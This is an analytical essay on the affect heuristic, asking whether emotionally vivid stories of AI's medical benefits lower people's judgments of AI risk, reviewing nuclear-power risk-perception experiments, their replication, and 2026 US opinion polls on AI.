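# Vivid stories of AI's benefits and how they affect judgments of AI risk

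## The question and the ideas behind it

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how risky and how useful something is by their overall feeling about it. Psychologists have used it to explain why people who learn that a technology such as nuclear power has larger benefits than they had thought tend to lower their estimate of its risks, even though they have learned nothing new about the risks. Some writers on AI suspect that the same happens with that technology. If they are right, emotionally vivid stories of AI's benefits could make the public, policymakers and perhaps experts less worried about its dangers than the evidence warrants.

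Penn Medicine's *AI tool helps find life-saving medicine for rare disease* (2025) is a good example of such a story. A man had idiopathic multicentric Castleman's disease, in which the immune system floods the body with inflammatory proteins until organs begin to fail. Several treatments had not worked, and he was about to enter hospice care. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used machine learning to search 4,000 existing medicines for one that might help. The top result was adalimumab, an antibody that doctors prescribe for arthritis and Crohn's disease. The team's laboratory work supported this choice, since patients with the most severe disease had raised activity in the protein that adalimumab blocks. The patient's doctor in Vancouver and David Fajgenbaum, the study's senior author, who has the disease himself, decided to try it. By February 2025 the man was almost two years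 into remission.

On the face of it, a reader should conclude very little from this case about the risks of AI. It is evidence that a machine-learning model can point doctors to a useful drug, which has no bearing on whether hiring software discriminates, how many jobs will disappear or whether a future system could escape human control. The program that ranked the medicines is also very different from the general-purpose models behind most warnings about AI, though both are called AI. One could argue that the story should raise concern slightly, since a technology powerful enough to find a cure that specialists missed is probably powerful enough to do harm too. A reader could also reasonably take some reassurance from the fact that the doctors had laboratory evidence as well as the model's ranking before they acted. It would be much harder to justify worrying less about AI in general just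 because the story is heartening. Whether people do worry less after reading such a story is an empirical question.

### Feelings, facts and stories

Affect has a narrower meaning here than emotion. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) define it as the feeling, conscious or not, that a thing is good or bad. Their examples are the feelings that come quickly with the words "treasure" and "hate". They argue that people's ideas of things carry strong or faint tags of such feelings, and that a person facing a hard judgment consults all the tags attached to the thing being judged. This takes less effort than weighing pros and cons or recalling relevant cases, especially when the question is complicated or the person has little attention to spare.

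If people draw on the same pool of feelings to judge both risk and benefit, then the better they feel about something, the safer and more useful it should seem. Judged risk should therefore fall as judged benefit rises, a pattern researchers call the inverse relationship. This is odd because actual risks and benefits often rise together. People accept harsh drugs and volatile investments because they expect more from them.

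Feelings can still be a useful guide to decisions. Slovic and colleagues draw on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes kept their intelligence and memory but lost much of their ability to feel and to decide in their own interest. In a card game, they kept drawing from decks with attractive payoffs and occasional ruinous losses, which other players learned to avoid. The narrower concern about AI is that people will use a feeling that has a good source, such as a patient's recovery, to answer a question on which the recovery has no bearing.

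Messages about benefits come in two forms, and a single news item can contain both. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) describes how researchers from OpenAI and Boston Children's Hospital ran the genetic data of 18 patients through a new model and solved cases that had puzzled doctors for years. The AI's part of the work took six to ten minutes per case. This is benefit information, meaning factual text about what a technology is good for, without a character or plot. The article also describes Kyra, aged 28, who had waited nearly two decades to learn that she has an extremely rare muscle disease and had not expected an answer in her lifetime. Her part is a benefit story, meaning a concrete and emotionally engaging account of a particular person or group whom the technology has helped. Stories also differ in how emotionally engaging they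 are. Penn Medicine's patient is unnamed, whereas *A new hope*, an article in the magazine Delayed Gratification, begins with two-year-old Jorie Kraus pushing a baby walker across her parents' sitting room in Minnesota, after doctors used AI to identify an old epilepsy drug for her genetic disorder.

Kyra told ABC News that AI could be very useful to researchers and that "we do have to be very cautious". She had more reason than most to feel warmly about the technology, yet she still judged its usefulness and its dangers separately. One patient's remark proves little, but it is a reminder that being grateful for AI doesn't automatically make someone less worried about its risks.

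### What a risk rating measures

Perceived risk is how risky a person says something is. For AI, the answer depends heavily on which harm the person has in mind. Some harms are already here, such as biased decisions, scams, fake content and the loss of particular jobs. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction, and people can worry about some forms of it more than others. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting autonomously.

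Pollsters do not always separate these harms. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) grouped cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity into one option, "safety and security". It was the most common choice, with 44% of Americans putting it among their top two concerns. The result does not show how many of them had extinction in mind and how many were thinking of scams.

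Even for a single harm, a rating can reflect whether AI could cause it at all, how likely that is, or how bad it would be. One person might give human extinction from AI a 2% chance and regard it as the worst thing that could happen. Another might be almost certain that AI will cost them their job, but expect to find a new one within the year. Both might tick "very risky" on the same five-point scale. If a heartening story then moved each of them down a point, the scale alone wouldn't show whether they now thought the harm less likely or less bad. The Quinnipiac question about survival concerns what AI "could potentially" do, which is about possibility, but how concerned people are presumably also depends on how likely they think it is. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of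 Republicans call the risks of AI very serious, and "serious" could mean likely or severe.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, uses the broadest kind of rating. Respondents read a description of AI that ranged from music recommendations and self-driving cars to medical research and military programs, then rated how risky all of this would be. For risk to society, 48.6% chose one of the top two points on the scale, compared with 34.7% for risk to the average American and 24.1% for risk to themselves. The matching figures for benefit hardly varied, at 25.5%, 22.7% and 25.3%. A risk rating therefore also depends on whose risk the person is rating, and a question that doesn't specify this will mix the different answers together.

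Survey questions that ask people to weigh AI's harms against its benefits are common, but they are close to useless for detecting the affect heuristic. Gallup (2026), for example, asks whether AI does more harm than good, and the share saying so rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. A person who learns of a new benefit should move away from "more harm than good" even if their view of the harms hasn't changed. To detect the affect heuristic, researchers need to ask about risk separately and see the answer change after a message that dealt only with benefits. Such a change in a judgment the message did not address is called a spillover.

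### The causal chain

The worry is that a benefit message makes people feel better about AI, that this feeling leads them to judge its risks as lower, and that this judgment weakens their support for policies meant to control those risks. The prediction fails if any of these steps does not happen. Readers of the Castleman's story may feel warmly about the doctors and the patient without feeling anything new about AI. They may come to like AI more but still rate the chance of catastrophe as they did before. Or they may think AI somewhat safer and still want strict rules, because they see rules as a precaution with little downside or because they distrust the companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

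Even if every link in the chain holds, the final effect can be very small. In the simplest model, the effects multiply. If a story improves feeling by 0.3 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary) and each further link passes on 0.3 of the change, the effect on policy preference is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027 standard deviations. These numbers are invented, though not unreasonable for research on persuasion. An experiment would need more than 20,000 people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably. A study of ordinary size that finds no change in support for regulation therefore does not show that the earlier links are broken, and a change in feeling is almost no evidence of a change in support for regulation.

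A benefit story could also change policy preferences without changing judgments of risk. A reader who wants more cures sooner may oppose a rule that would delay them, while still believing AI is as dangerous as before. This is a trade-off, possibly a sensible one, but an experimenter who measured only policy preferences could easily mistake it for the affect heuristic.

### How the idea reached AI

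Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, brought the argument into discussion of AI with a survey of psychological biases written for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The draft, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), starts from the thought that hardly anyone would choose to destroy the world, so if it happens, it will probably be by mistake. On this view, the study of systematic mistakes matters to anyone assessing such risks.

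The published chapter, Yudkowsky (2008), discusses the affect heuristic for about a page. It cites experiments by Melissa Finucane and colleagues in which information about benefits changed people's judgments of risk, and information about risks changed their judgments of benefit. It also cites a 2001 study of financial analysts by Ganzach. When the analysts judged unfamiliar stocks, they expected the ones they liked to bring high returns at low risk. With familiar stocks, they expected higher returns from riskier ones, in line with ordinary economic theory. Yudkowsky concluded that people rely on feeling when they know little. Because people know little about technologies that don't exist yet, they will tend to sort them into good and bad, and news of a benefit will make a risk seem less serious.

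He used himself as an example. At first, he expected more benefit from nanotechnology than from biotechnology, and worried more about an engineered virus than about the misuse of nanotechnology. He expected the most benefit from AI, which gave him "not the least anxiety". After years of closer work, his estimates of the relative benefits had barely changed, but his worries had reversed, and the most beneficial technologies now seemed to carry the most difficult risks.

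This is thin evidence about AI. The experiments concerned other technologies, applying findings about stock analysts to futurists is an extrapolation, and the one case involving AI is a man's recollection of his own change of mind. Yudkowsky accordingly wrote only that analysts with little information "may" rate technologies by feeling. His conclusion is best read as a plausible hypothesis.

Two other parts of the chapter bear on stories. In one, Yudkowsky describes a study in which people said they would pay $80 on average to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The usual explanation is that respondents were valuing a mental image of a single oil-soaked bird, which is the same whatever the number. If feeling is that insensitive to scale, one recovered patient might affect someone's overall impression of AI about as much as a danger to millions.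 The other part concerns vividness, which he thought could mislead in both directions. He complained that journalists cited the *Terminator* films as though they were documentaries, and in the draft he warned that detailed reassurances can create false confidence just as detailed threats create false alarm. The heuristic should also work in both directions, so that someone whom a frightening film has put off AI underrates what it can do for patients.

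### Public opinion in 2026

Yudkowsky was writing about technologies that most people knew almost nothing about, and this is less true of AI now. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March, 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI and 67% had used it at least a few times in the past month (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). But people learn little about catastrophic risk from using AI every day, so his argument may still apply to their judgments of that risk.

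In the same survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Respondents were far more optimistic about medicine than about any other field in the survey. 24% expected a positive effect on the effectiveness of government, and 19% expected one on the economy. For the country as a whole, 17% expected a positive effect and 42% expected a negative one.

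Later polls had similar results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a second round in June and July, when 68% said "too little". The rise is within sampling error, and the center did not repeat the medical question. In October, half of Navigator Research's respondents named health and science among the two things about AI that made them most hopeful, and 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought so in late September.

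Many people evidently both hope that AI will improve medicine and want it regulated. Good news about cures may do little to calm them, or the demand for regulation might be even higher without it. Testing this in an experiment is harder because a majority already believes in the medical benefits. Another message about them may not tell people much, though a story might still affect how they feel.

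The breakdown by attitude fits the affect heuristic somewhat better. Among people who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI's impact would be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. The second group was only 7% of the sample, or about 90 people, so its figure could be off by ten points or more, but the gap is too wide to be chance. The cause of the gap is unclear. Good feelings about AI might lower the demand for regulation, or people who have thought about the dangers and concluded they are small might for that reason be both optimistic about AI and less concerned about regulating it. Party plays some role too, since Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats and less likely to say "too little".

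The Wisconsin figures fit the theory less well. Men rated AI as less risky for society and more beneficial than women did, which is the inverse relationship, but the pattern does not hold across age groups. Eom and colleagues found that people over 65 were the least likely to call AI risky, at 44.1%, and also the least likely to call it beneficial, at 20.0%. Those aged 26 to 35 were the most likely to see benefits and the second most likely to see risks. Group averages can hide a different pattern among individuals, so these figures do not refute the theory. A single poll also cannot show how a benefit message affects a person's judgment of risk. To test that, researchers have to give the message to some people, withhold it from others and compare their answers.

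## How benefit information lowers perceived risk

The best-known experiments of this kind concern nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tried to explain why perceived risk and perceived benefit are inversely related, when actual risks and benefits should, if anything, rise together. People tend to see vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and cigarettes, alcohol and food additives as risky and not very beneficial.

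Finucane and colleagues argue that risk and benefit are probably positively correlated in the world, because society tends to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. An activity with large benefits may be dangerous, like surgery, or fairly safe, like vaccination, but an activity with small benefits is usually safe. Three of the four combinations of high and low are therefore common and one is rare. If the three common ones were equally frequent and the fourth never occurred, the correlation between risk and benefit would be +0.5. (Correlations range from −1, where one thing always falls as the other rises, to +1, where they always rise together.) The paper offers no measurements of actual risks and benefits to support this argument, and cigarettes are an exception, since they are dangerous and have little benefit but remain legal. Bans also take time, so there is less reason to expect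 a positive correlation among new technologies.

### Liking as the explanation

Finucane and colleagues trace the inverse relationship to a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff and others, in which members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands rated 30 activities and technologies. But Fox-Glassman and Weber, who repeated the study in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), report no significant relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit in either version.

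Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic provided better evidence in 1994. They found that the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit was linked to how much a person liked the activity. People tended to call activities they liked beneficial and safe, and those they disliked useless and dangerous. The natural explanation is that liking an activity leads people to rate its benefits higher and its risks lower.

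But the same pattern could arise without any reliance on feeling. People asked how risky nuclear power is might weigh its dangers against its advantages and report the balance, then do the same when asked about its benefits. Their ratings of risk and benefit would then be inversely related even though they had thought carefully about both. Alhakami and Slovic's design could not rule this out, so Finucane and colleagues ran experiments.

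If both ratings come from one overall feeling, then information about one should spill over to the other. This gives four predictions.

| What a text says about a technology | Overall feeling | Predicted change in the other rating |
|---|---|---|
| Its benefits are high | Improves | Perceived risk falls |
| Its benefits are low | Worsens | Perceived risk rises |
| Its risks are high | Worsens | Perceived benefit falls |
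| Its risks are low | Improves | Perceived benefit rises |

The rival prediction is that the other rating does not change, since the text gives the reader no reason to change it. The prediction that matters for good news about AI is that people perceive less risk when they learn that the benefits are high. The other three predictions are useful mainly for testing the theory.

### Ratings under time pressure

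Finucane and colleagues began with a study that gave people no information. They reasoned that people in a hurry would rely more on feeling, which would make the inverse relationship stronger.

Fifty-four first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia each rated 23 hazards, ranging from bicycles and surfing to pesticides and nuclear power plants. They rated each hazard's risk and benefit to Australian society on seven-point scales. For 28 of the students, an on-screen clock counted down 5.2 seconds, after which a sign flashed and the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit.

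The researchers computed the correlation between risk and benefit in three ways, and it matters which one a reader looks at.

One way to measure the link between perceived benefit and perceived risk is to average everyone's ratings of each hazard, then correlate average benefit with average risk across hazards. The correlation was −0.80 under time pressure and −0.75 without it. These correlations are very strong, but they provide little evidence for the affect heuristic, because people may simply be right about many of the hazards. For example, solar power is useful and fairly safe, while cigarettes are neither. Dropping those two weakened the correlations to −0.69 and −0.62.

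Another way is to correlate each student's ratings across hazards. The average correlation was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference only approached significance, even on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than a two-sided one.

The most relevant analysis compares different people's ratings of the same hazard. If the theory is right, a student who feels good about mobile phones should rate them as more beneficial and less risky than a student who doesn't. The average correlation between perceived benefit and perceived risk was −0.37 under time pressure and only −0.12 without it. For alcohol it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without, and for nuclear power plants −0.30 and −0.07. The correlation was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 hazards, with microwave ovens and mobile phones among the exceptions, but the difference was individually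 statistically significant for only five.

This is decent evidence that hurry strengthens the link. Careless clicking can't easily explain it, because random errors in the ratings would weaken a correlation. But the groups were small, and the same few people produced all 23 comparisons, so 19 out of 23 is weaker evidence than it seems. The difference in time was also slight, and even the students without the clock answered quickly. They took about 127 seconds to rate the risks of all the hazards, or 5.5 seconds per hazard, compared with about 101 seconds, or 4.4 per hazard, for those with the clock.

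The correlation of −0.12 is weak, with perceived benefit accounting for less than 2% of the variation in perceived risk. Alhakami and Slovic had found stronger correlations for many of the same items. Finucane and colleagues suggest that the earlier participants, who were American, may have felt rushed because the ratings were part of a longer session, or that Australians may see these hazards differently.

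### Moving one rating by addressing the other

The second study is the one that people usually cite for the claim that news of benefits lowers perceived risk. Finucane and colleagues asked undergraduates at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives to American society on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated all three again. (The paper gives the number of students as 213 in one place and 219 in another. The sizes of the four groups add up to 219.)

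Students were randomly assigned to read that the benefits of all three technologies were high, that the benefits were low, that the risks were high, or that the risks were low. Those who read about benefits were told in the instructions that the technologies also had risks but that the texts would not cover them, and those who read about risks were told the same about benefits.

In one example from the paper, students read a text on the low risks of nuclear power. The text said that the industry's accident rate was comparable with that of other electricity producers, that every plant had federal regulators on site, and that even the accident at Three Mile Island had harmed nobody's health. As intended, students lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk by 0.87 points, from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their rating of its benefits by almost as much, 0.77 points, from 5.25 to 6.02,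 although the only benefit the text mentioned was that nuclear plants produce electricity, which the students presumably knew.

Four kinds of text on three technologies make 12 such cases. For each case, Finucane and colleagues divided the change in the average rating by the standard error (a measure of how uncertain that average is), both for the attribute that the text addressed and for the one it didn't. Across the 12 cases, the correlation between the two results was −0.75. When the rating of the addressed attribute went up, the other rating generally went down, and vice versa. The two exceptions were the texts on the low benefits of nuclear power and of food preservatives.

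The correlation of −0.75 shows that the average changes mostly went in the predicted directions, but not that nearly every student behaved as predicted. Each of the 12 points is an average over more than 50 students, and averaging removes most of the differences between them. Six of the points come from texts meant to raise a rating and six from texts meant to lower one, so the points should fall into two clusters at opposite corners of a graph. Two such clusters produce a strong correlation even if there is no pattern within either. The points are also not independent, because each group of students supplied three. Each change is divided by its standard error, so the correlation doesn't measure how far anyone's ratings moved on the scale.

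Individual answers were much less consistent. Counting each student's response to each text as a trial gives 657 trials. The text changed the rating it was about in the intended direction in 50% of them, left it the same in 33%, and moved it the wrong way in 16%. In the 331 trials where the text worked as intended, the other rating moved as predicted in 45%, stayed the same in 31%, and moved the opposite way in 23%. Both ratings therefore moved as predicted in about 150 of the 657 trials, or 23%.

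Even the comparison of 45% with 23% slightly overstates the support for the theory. Although students were assigned texts at random, chance did not determine whose ratings then moved. A student who happened to feel better about nuclear power the second time might have lowered the risk rating and raised the benefit rating regardless of the text, and would still count as a success. It is safer to look at all 657 trials together, which show a real but modest tendency. The rating that the text did not address moved as predicted in 34% of them and the opposite way in 22%, but the most common result, in 44%, was no change.

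### A larger replication

Researchers cited the experiment thousands of times, but for two decades no one repeated it directly. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, then ran it again with the original texts on 776 people in the United States and 776 in the United Kingdom. They published their plans in advance, which limits the room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They also excluded people who had guessed the hypothesis and might therefore have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

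Three of the four predictions held. On the ten-point scales, the high-benefit texts lowered perceived risk by 0.62 points on average. The high-risk texts lowered perceived benefit by 1.01, and the low-risk texts raised it by 0.74. The fourth prediction was that the low-benefit texts would raise perceived risk, but it fell by 0.14 in that group.

Efendic and colleagues repeated the original analysis and got correlations across the 12 points of −0.87 for the American sample and −0.84 for the British one. Their main analysis used mixed-effects models and is stronger for two reasons. First, counting how often a rating moved in the right direction treats a move from 7 to 6 the same as a move from 7 to 2, whereas a mixed-effects model uses the size of every change. Second, each participant rated three technologies, and a person who is easily swayed will probably be swayed on all three. Treating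 those answers as if they came from three different people makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The model avoids this by allowing for each person's general tendency to shift up or down, and it does the same for each technology.

The approach also adjusts for people's initial ratings. Someone who already rates the risk of natural gas at 1 can't lower it, and people who give extreme ratings tend to give more moderate ones when asked again, whatever they read in between. Without an adjustment, both would distort the estimate of the text's effect. In principle, the approach also lets researchers generalise to technologies they didn't test, but the experiment included only three, which is too few for this to be much use.

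Neither experiment had a group that read nothing, so a change between the first and second ratings may partly reflect the effect of answering the same question twice. Comparing groups that read opposite messages removes this effect. Readers of the high-benefit texts lowered their risk ratings by 0.48 points more than readers of the low-benefit texts did. The change in benefit ratings differed by 1.75 points between readers of the high-risk and low-risk texts, more than three times as much.

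The risk texts changed risk ratings somewhat more than the benefit texts changed benefit ratings. By the model's estimates, the high and low risk texts left risk ratings about 2.8 points apart, while the high and low benefit texts left benefit ratings about 2.3 points apart. This explains only a small part of why the risk texts also had a larger effect on the other rating. Roughly a fifth of the change in perceived benefit carried over to perceived risk, compared with more than three-fifths in the other direction. If this holds for AI, a frightening message should reduce perceived benefits more than a hopeful message reduces perceived risks.

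Efendic and colleagues suggest two reasons why the low-benefit texts didn't raise perceived risk. Information about risk may stir up more feeling than information about benefit. Alternatively, people may sense that useless things are seldom very dangerous, and this may cancel out the increase in perceived risk that comes from liking the technology less. The second explanation seems plausible for a text that calls a technology unimpressive, since learning that natural gas can't run a refrigerator, for example, is disappointing but gives readers little reason for alarm.

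People who read only about high benefits lower their risk ratings by about half a point on a ten-point scale. This finding is solid, at least for these texts and technologies. Both experiments collected the second ratings right after the reading, so neither shows whether the change would last until the next day. Neither experiment measured how people felt about the technology, and researchers still disagree about whether feeling or some kind of reasoning produces the spillover.

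### Other technologies, and cases where the pattern is missing

Much of the other support is correlational. Efendic and colleagues mention studies that found the inverse relationship in judgments of investments, wood smoke pollution and, in work by Kenny Skagerlund and others in 2020, many other hazards and activities. These correlations show that people who see more benefit also see less risk, but they can't show that telling someone about a benefit would lower their perception of the risk. The main exception is a 2014 study of new consumer products by Jesse King and Paul Slovic, who used a method similar to that of the Oregon experiment. Their analysis had the same weakness, since it relied on counting how often ratings moved in the predicted direction.

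Self-driving cars are the closest of these technologies to what people now think of as AI. In a survey of 1,484 American drivers, reported in *The Influence of Feelings While Driving Regular Cars* (Raue, D'Ambrosio and colleagues, 2019), those who thought self-driving cars more beneficial thought them less risky, with a correlation of −0.46. That is stronger than the average that Finucane and colleagues found even under time pressure. Efendic and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to cite the survey as a failure to find the inverse relationship.

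The results on feelings did not fit. Raue and colleagues asked people how they felt when driving an ordinary car, on the theory that those who had never been in a self-driving car would draw on their feelings about the most similar thing they knew. If so, people with bad feelings about driving should have rated self-driving cars as riskier and less beneficial. Instead, drivers who often felt afraid, irritable or upset at the wheel rated them as both riskier and more beneficial, after the researchers controlled for factors such as gender, years of driving, knowledge and experience with driver-assistance features.

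An obvious reason for the higher benefit rating is that a self-driving car has more to offer someone who hates driving. Raue and colleagues also suggest that negative feelings may lead people to analyse the matter more carefully. The result is a weak objection to the affect heuristic, since the feelings were about ordinary driving rather than self-driving cars. Those feelings were also barely related to the perceived risk of self-driving cars, with a correlation of 0.02 before the adjustments. All the factors in the model together explained only 3% of the variation in perceived risk.

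Another of their results seems closer to what the theory predicts. People who felt alert and attentive when driving saw more risk and less benefit in self-driving cars. The researchers interpreted those feelings as a sense of control, and people may have disliked the thought of giving that control up.

Fox-Glassman and Weber's study is a more genuine failure. In August 2013 they recruited 83 American adults online to judge the same 30 activities and technologies as in 1978. They excluded eight who had clearly not read the instructions. Of the remaining 75, 42 judged only benefits and 33 only risks. Participants gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so something twice as risky got 20. Across the 30 items, average benefit explained 0.5% of the variation in average risk.

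The individual scores show why. Vaccinations scored 70 for benefit and 20 for risk, and smoking scored 13 and 56, which fits the inverse relationship. But motor vehicles (60 and 50), police work (61 and 54) and food colouring (17 and 17) don't fit it. Neither does nuclear power, the most common example in this literature, which had the second-highest risk score, 64, and a well above average benefit score, 58.

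Several features of the study probably made an inverse relationship less likely. Participants judging risk had to consider only the risk of dying, without subtracting any benefits. Those judging benefits had to consider jobs, money, enjoyment and health, and ignore the risks. The whole task took an average of 90 minutes, compared with a few seconds per item in the Australian experiment. People who are thinking this carefully about a narrow question have less need to rely on a general impression. This explanation fits the theory, but it is a guess, because the study did not compare careful judgments with hasty ones.

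The larger problem with using this result against the affect heuristic is that it compares hazards with each other. Since no participant judged both risk and benefit, it can't show whether the people who liked nuclear power most also thought it safest. The correlation also depends on which hazards are included. A list with many dangerous but valuable jobs will produce a different correlation from one that runs from solar power to cigarettes, even if the same people rate both lists in the same way. With only 30 items, the estimate is also imprecise. It is good evidence against a correlation as strong as −0.75 across these hazards, but not against a weak one.

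The pattern has long been inconsistent for health, too. In the 1984 study *Characterising the Perceived Risks and Benefits of Some Health Issues*, 159 people judged 15 health-related items, and perceived risk rose with perceived benefit for some items and fell for others. Raue and colleagues also cite a 2015 finding by Joanna Sokolowska and Patrycja Sleboda that the inverse relationship shrank or disappeared when people judged at a more concrete level.

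These exceptions suggest that the inverse relationship is common but depends on the question. It appears most reliably when people give quick, general ratings of a broad category. A question about how risky "AI" is would fit that description better than a question about the chance that a particular system causes a particular kind of accident. None of the studies in which the relationship was absent gave people new information about benefits and then measured whether perceived risk changed. These studies limit how general the pattern is, but they don't contradict the experiments in which a text about benefits lowered perceived risk.

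### What the participants read

Participants in these experiments on affect read unemotional text. The passage on the high benefits of nuclear power is about 100 words long. It states that nuclear plants don't depend on a shrinking supply of fossil fuels or on oil from distant countries, that they can produce an almost unlimited amount of electricity, and that they will help meet growing demand and so contribute to the country's prosperity. It reads like an industry brochure, with no characters or events.

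The low-benefit text is just as dry. It lists alternatives to nuclear power, such as wind turbines, energy conservation and generators attached to factory boilers. It calls nuclear power's share of American electricity "only a small percentage", while the high-benefit text calls it "a substantial proportion". Both phrases presumably describe the same number, so some of what the texts changed may have been readers' impression of that share rather than their knowledge.

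The high-risk text is the most openly emotional and also the longest, at about 160 words. It describes radioactive waste that people will have to guard for thousands of years, plutonium that could end up in weapons, and plants that can fail in ways nobody can control. This alarming prose might partly explain why risk information had the larger spillover in the replication. If so, a more stirring text about benefits might have lowered perceived risk by more than half a point.

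But even the high-risk text has no characters. It mentions Three Mile Island and Chernobyl in one sentence as examples of the dangers of running a plant, and does not describe what happened at either place or to whom. All four texts on nuclear power are plain information, more like a count of the cases a diagnostic model solved than the story of Kyra's two decades of waiting for an answer.

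## Whether the link is feeling or inference

The affect heuristic predicts that good news about a technology will lower its perceived risk, but several other processes would lower it too. To show that feeling is the cause, researchers would have to measure how people feel about a technology before and after reading about its benefits, then check that their risk ratings change with those feelings. Neither Finucane and colleagues nor Efendic and colleagues did this. Efendic and colleagues write that a more cognitive explanation remains plausible.

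If good news reassures people through feeling, a heartening story could make AI seem safer even if it is no evidence of safety. If good news reassures them through inference, a story will do so only to the extent that they take it as a sign of safety, and some of that reassurance may be justified.

| Explanation | Why good news would lower a risk rating | What else should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
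| Affect | People like the technology more and consult that feeling when they judge its risk | The drop occurs mainly in people whose feelings improve, and a good mood from an unrelated source has a similar effect |
| Net judgment | People subtract the benefits from the dangers and report what is left | The rating falls, but estimates of deaths or accidents do not |
| Reading "risky" as "bad" | People answer as if the question were whether the technology is good or bad overall | The rating falls only when the question is loosely worded |
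| Ease of recall | Successes come to mind more easily and harms less easily | People who have read the news can think of fewer harms |
| Reasonable inference | People treat the news as evidence of safety | The drop disappears when the news is no evidence of safety |

More than one of these explanations could be true at once. The net judgment and the loose reading of "risky", unlike the others, concern what people mean by their answer. Someone who subtracts benefits from dangers may think a reactor accident is as likely as before and still give a lower risk rating. The lower rating isn't a mistake about the danger, but a researcher who reads it as an estimate of the danger alone will misinterpret it.

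### What people mean by a risk rating

The main evidence for net judgments is fairly old. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed questionnaires from the late 1970s in which 175 people rated 90 products, technologies and activities. They dropped six items, including terrorism and warfare, and averaged the ratings of the other 84. They used regression to find which characteristics went with a high risk rating when the others were held constant.

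When people expected items to kill similar numbers, they rated the more pleasant and more economically useful ones as less risky. Perceived risk was 0.19 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in pleasure and 0.14 lower for the same increase in economic benefit. It was 0.37 higher for each standard deviation increase in expected deaths. Pleasure mattered much more for technologies than for products and activities. Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that a risk rating is a "net" rating of whether something leaves people better or worse off. They suggested that promoters of a hazardous technology might do well to stress its benefits and not only argue that its risks are small.

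The questionnaire asked specifically about the risk of dying, so benefits seem to have influenced answers to a fairly clear question. But the same data fit the affect heuristic at least as well. Participants also rated how much dread each item aroused "on the level of a gut reaction", and benefits went with lower dread even more strongly than with lower perceived risk, at 0.38 for pleasure and 0.28 for economic benefit. Expected deaths were almost unrelated to dread. If people were merely subtracting benefits when they filled in the risk scale, it is not obvious why benefits would be more closely tied to their gut reactions than to their risk ratings. Averages over 175 people also can't show that any individual subtracted benefits from risk.

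The same doubt applies to the link with liking reported in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994), because an overall evaluation can be a feeling or the result of adding up pros and cons.

Finucane and colleagues designed their time-pressure study to rule out deliberate calculation, which takes effort and should play a smaller part when people are in a hurry. The inverse relationship was stronger under time pressure, which is reasonable evidence against deliberate calculation. But it doesn't rule out the possibility, raised by Efendic and colleagues in their discussion, that people read "risky" as "bad". Reading a word loosely takes no effort, and people with five seconds per item may well do it more often.

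The experiment with texts does even less to show whether readers rely on feeling or subtract benefit from risk, because it tested the feeling explanation only against the possibility that readers judge risk and benefit separately. Readers who subtract would have more benefit to subtract after learning that nuclear power is more useful than they had thought, so they would lower their risk rating, just as readers relying on feeling would. Finucane and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their studies rules out cognitive strategies.

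The experiments on nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives used only general ratings of risk. More concrete questions would help, such as how many of 100 reactors will have a serious accident in the next 20 years, or how likely an AI system is to cause a given number of deaths by a given date. If reading about benefits lowered these estimates too, it would be hard to argue that only the meaning of "risky" had shifted.

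### Feeling and memory

There is good evidence that feelings can change judgments of risk. In a 1983 experiment, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky used newspaper articles to put people in a particular mood, and the mood affected their later judgments of risks. Reasonable inference can't explain this, because a mood with an unrelated source is not evidence about a hazard. The mood could still have worked partly through memory, since people in a bad mood may find it easier to think of bad things. The experiment also doesn't show that feelings caused the change in risk judgments when students read about the advantages of nuclear power.

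Efendic and colleagues looked at mood in their American sample, and their paper lists three possible effects. Mood might strengthen or weaken the link between the two ratings, shift both ratings without changing the link, or interfere with the effect of bad news. They found that the link was slightly stronger in people who said they felt pleasant, and they suggest that people in a good mood rely more on mental shortcuts. I would not put much weight on this, and neither do they, because few participants were in a bad mood and the study did not assign moods at random.

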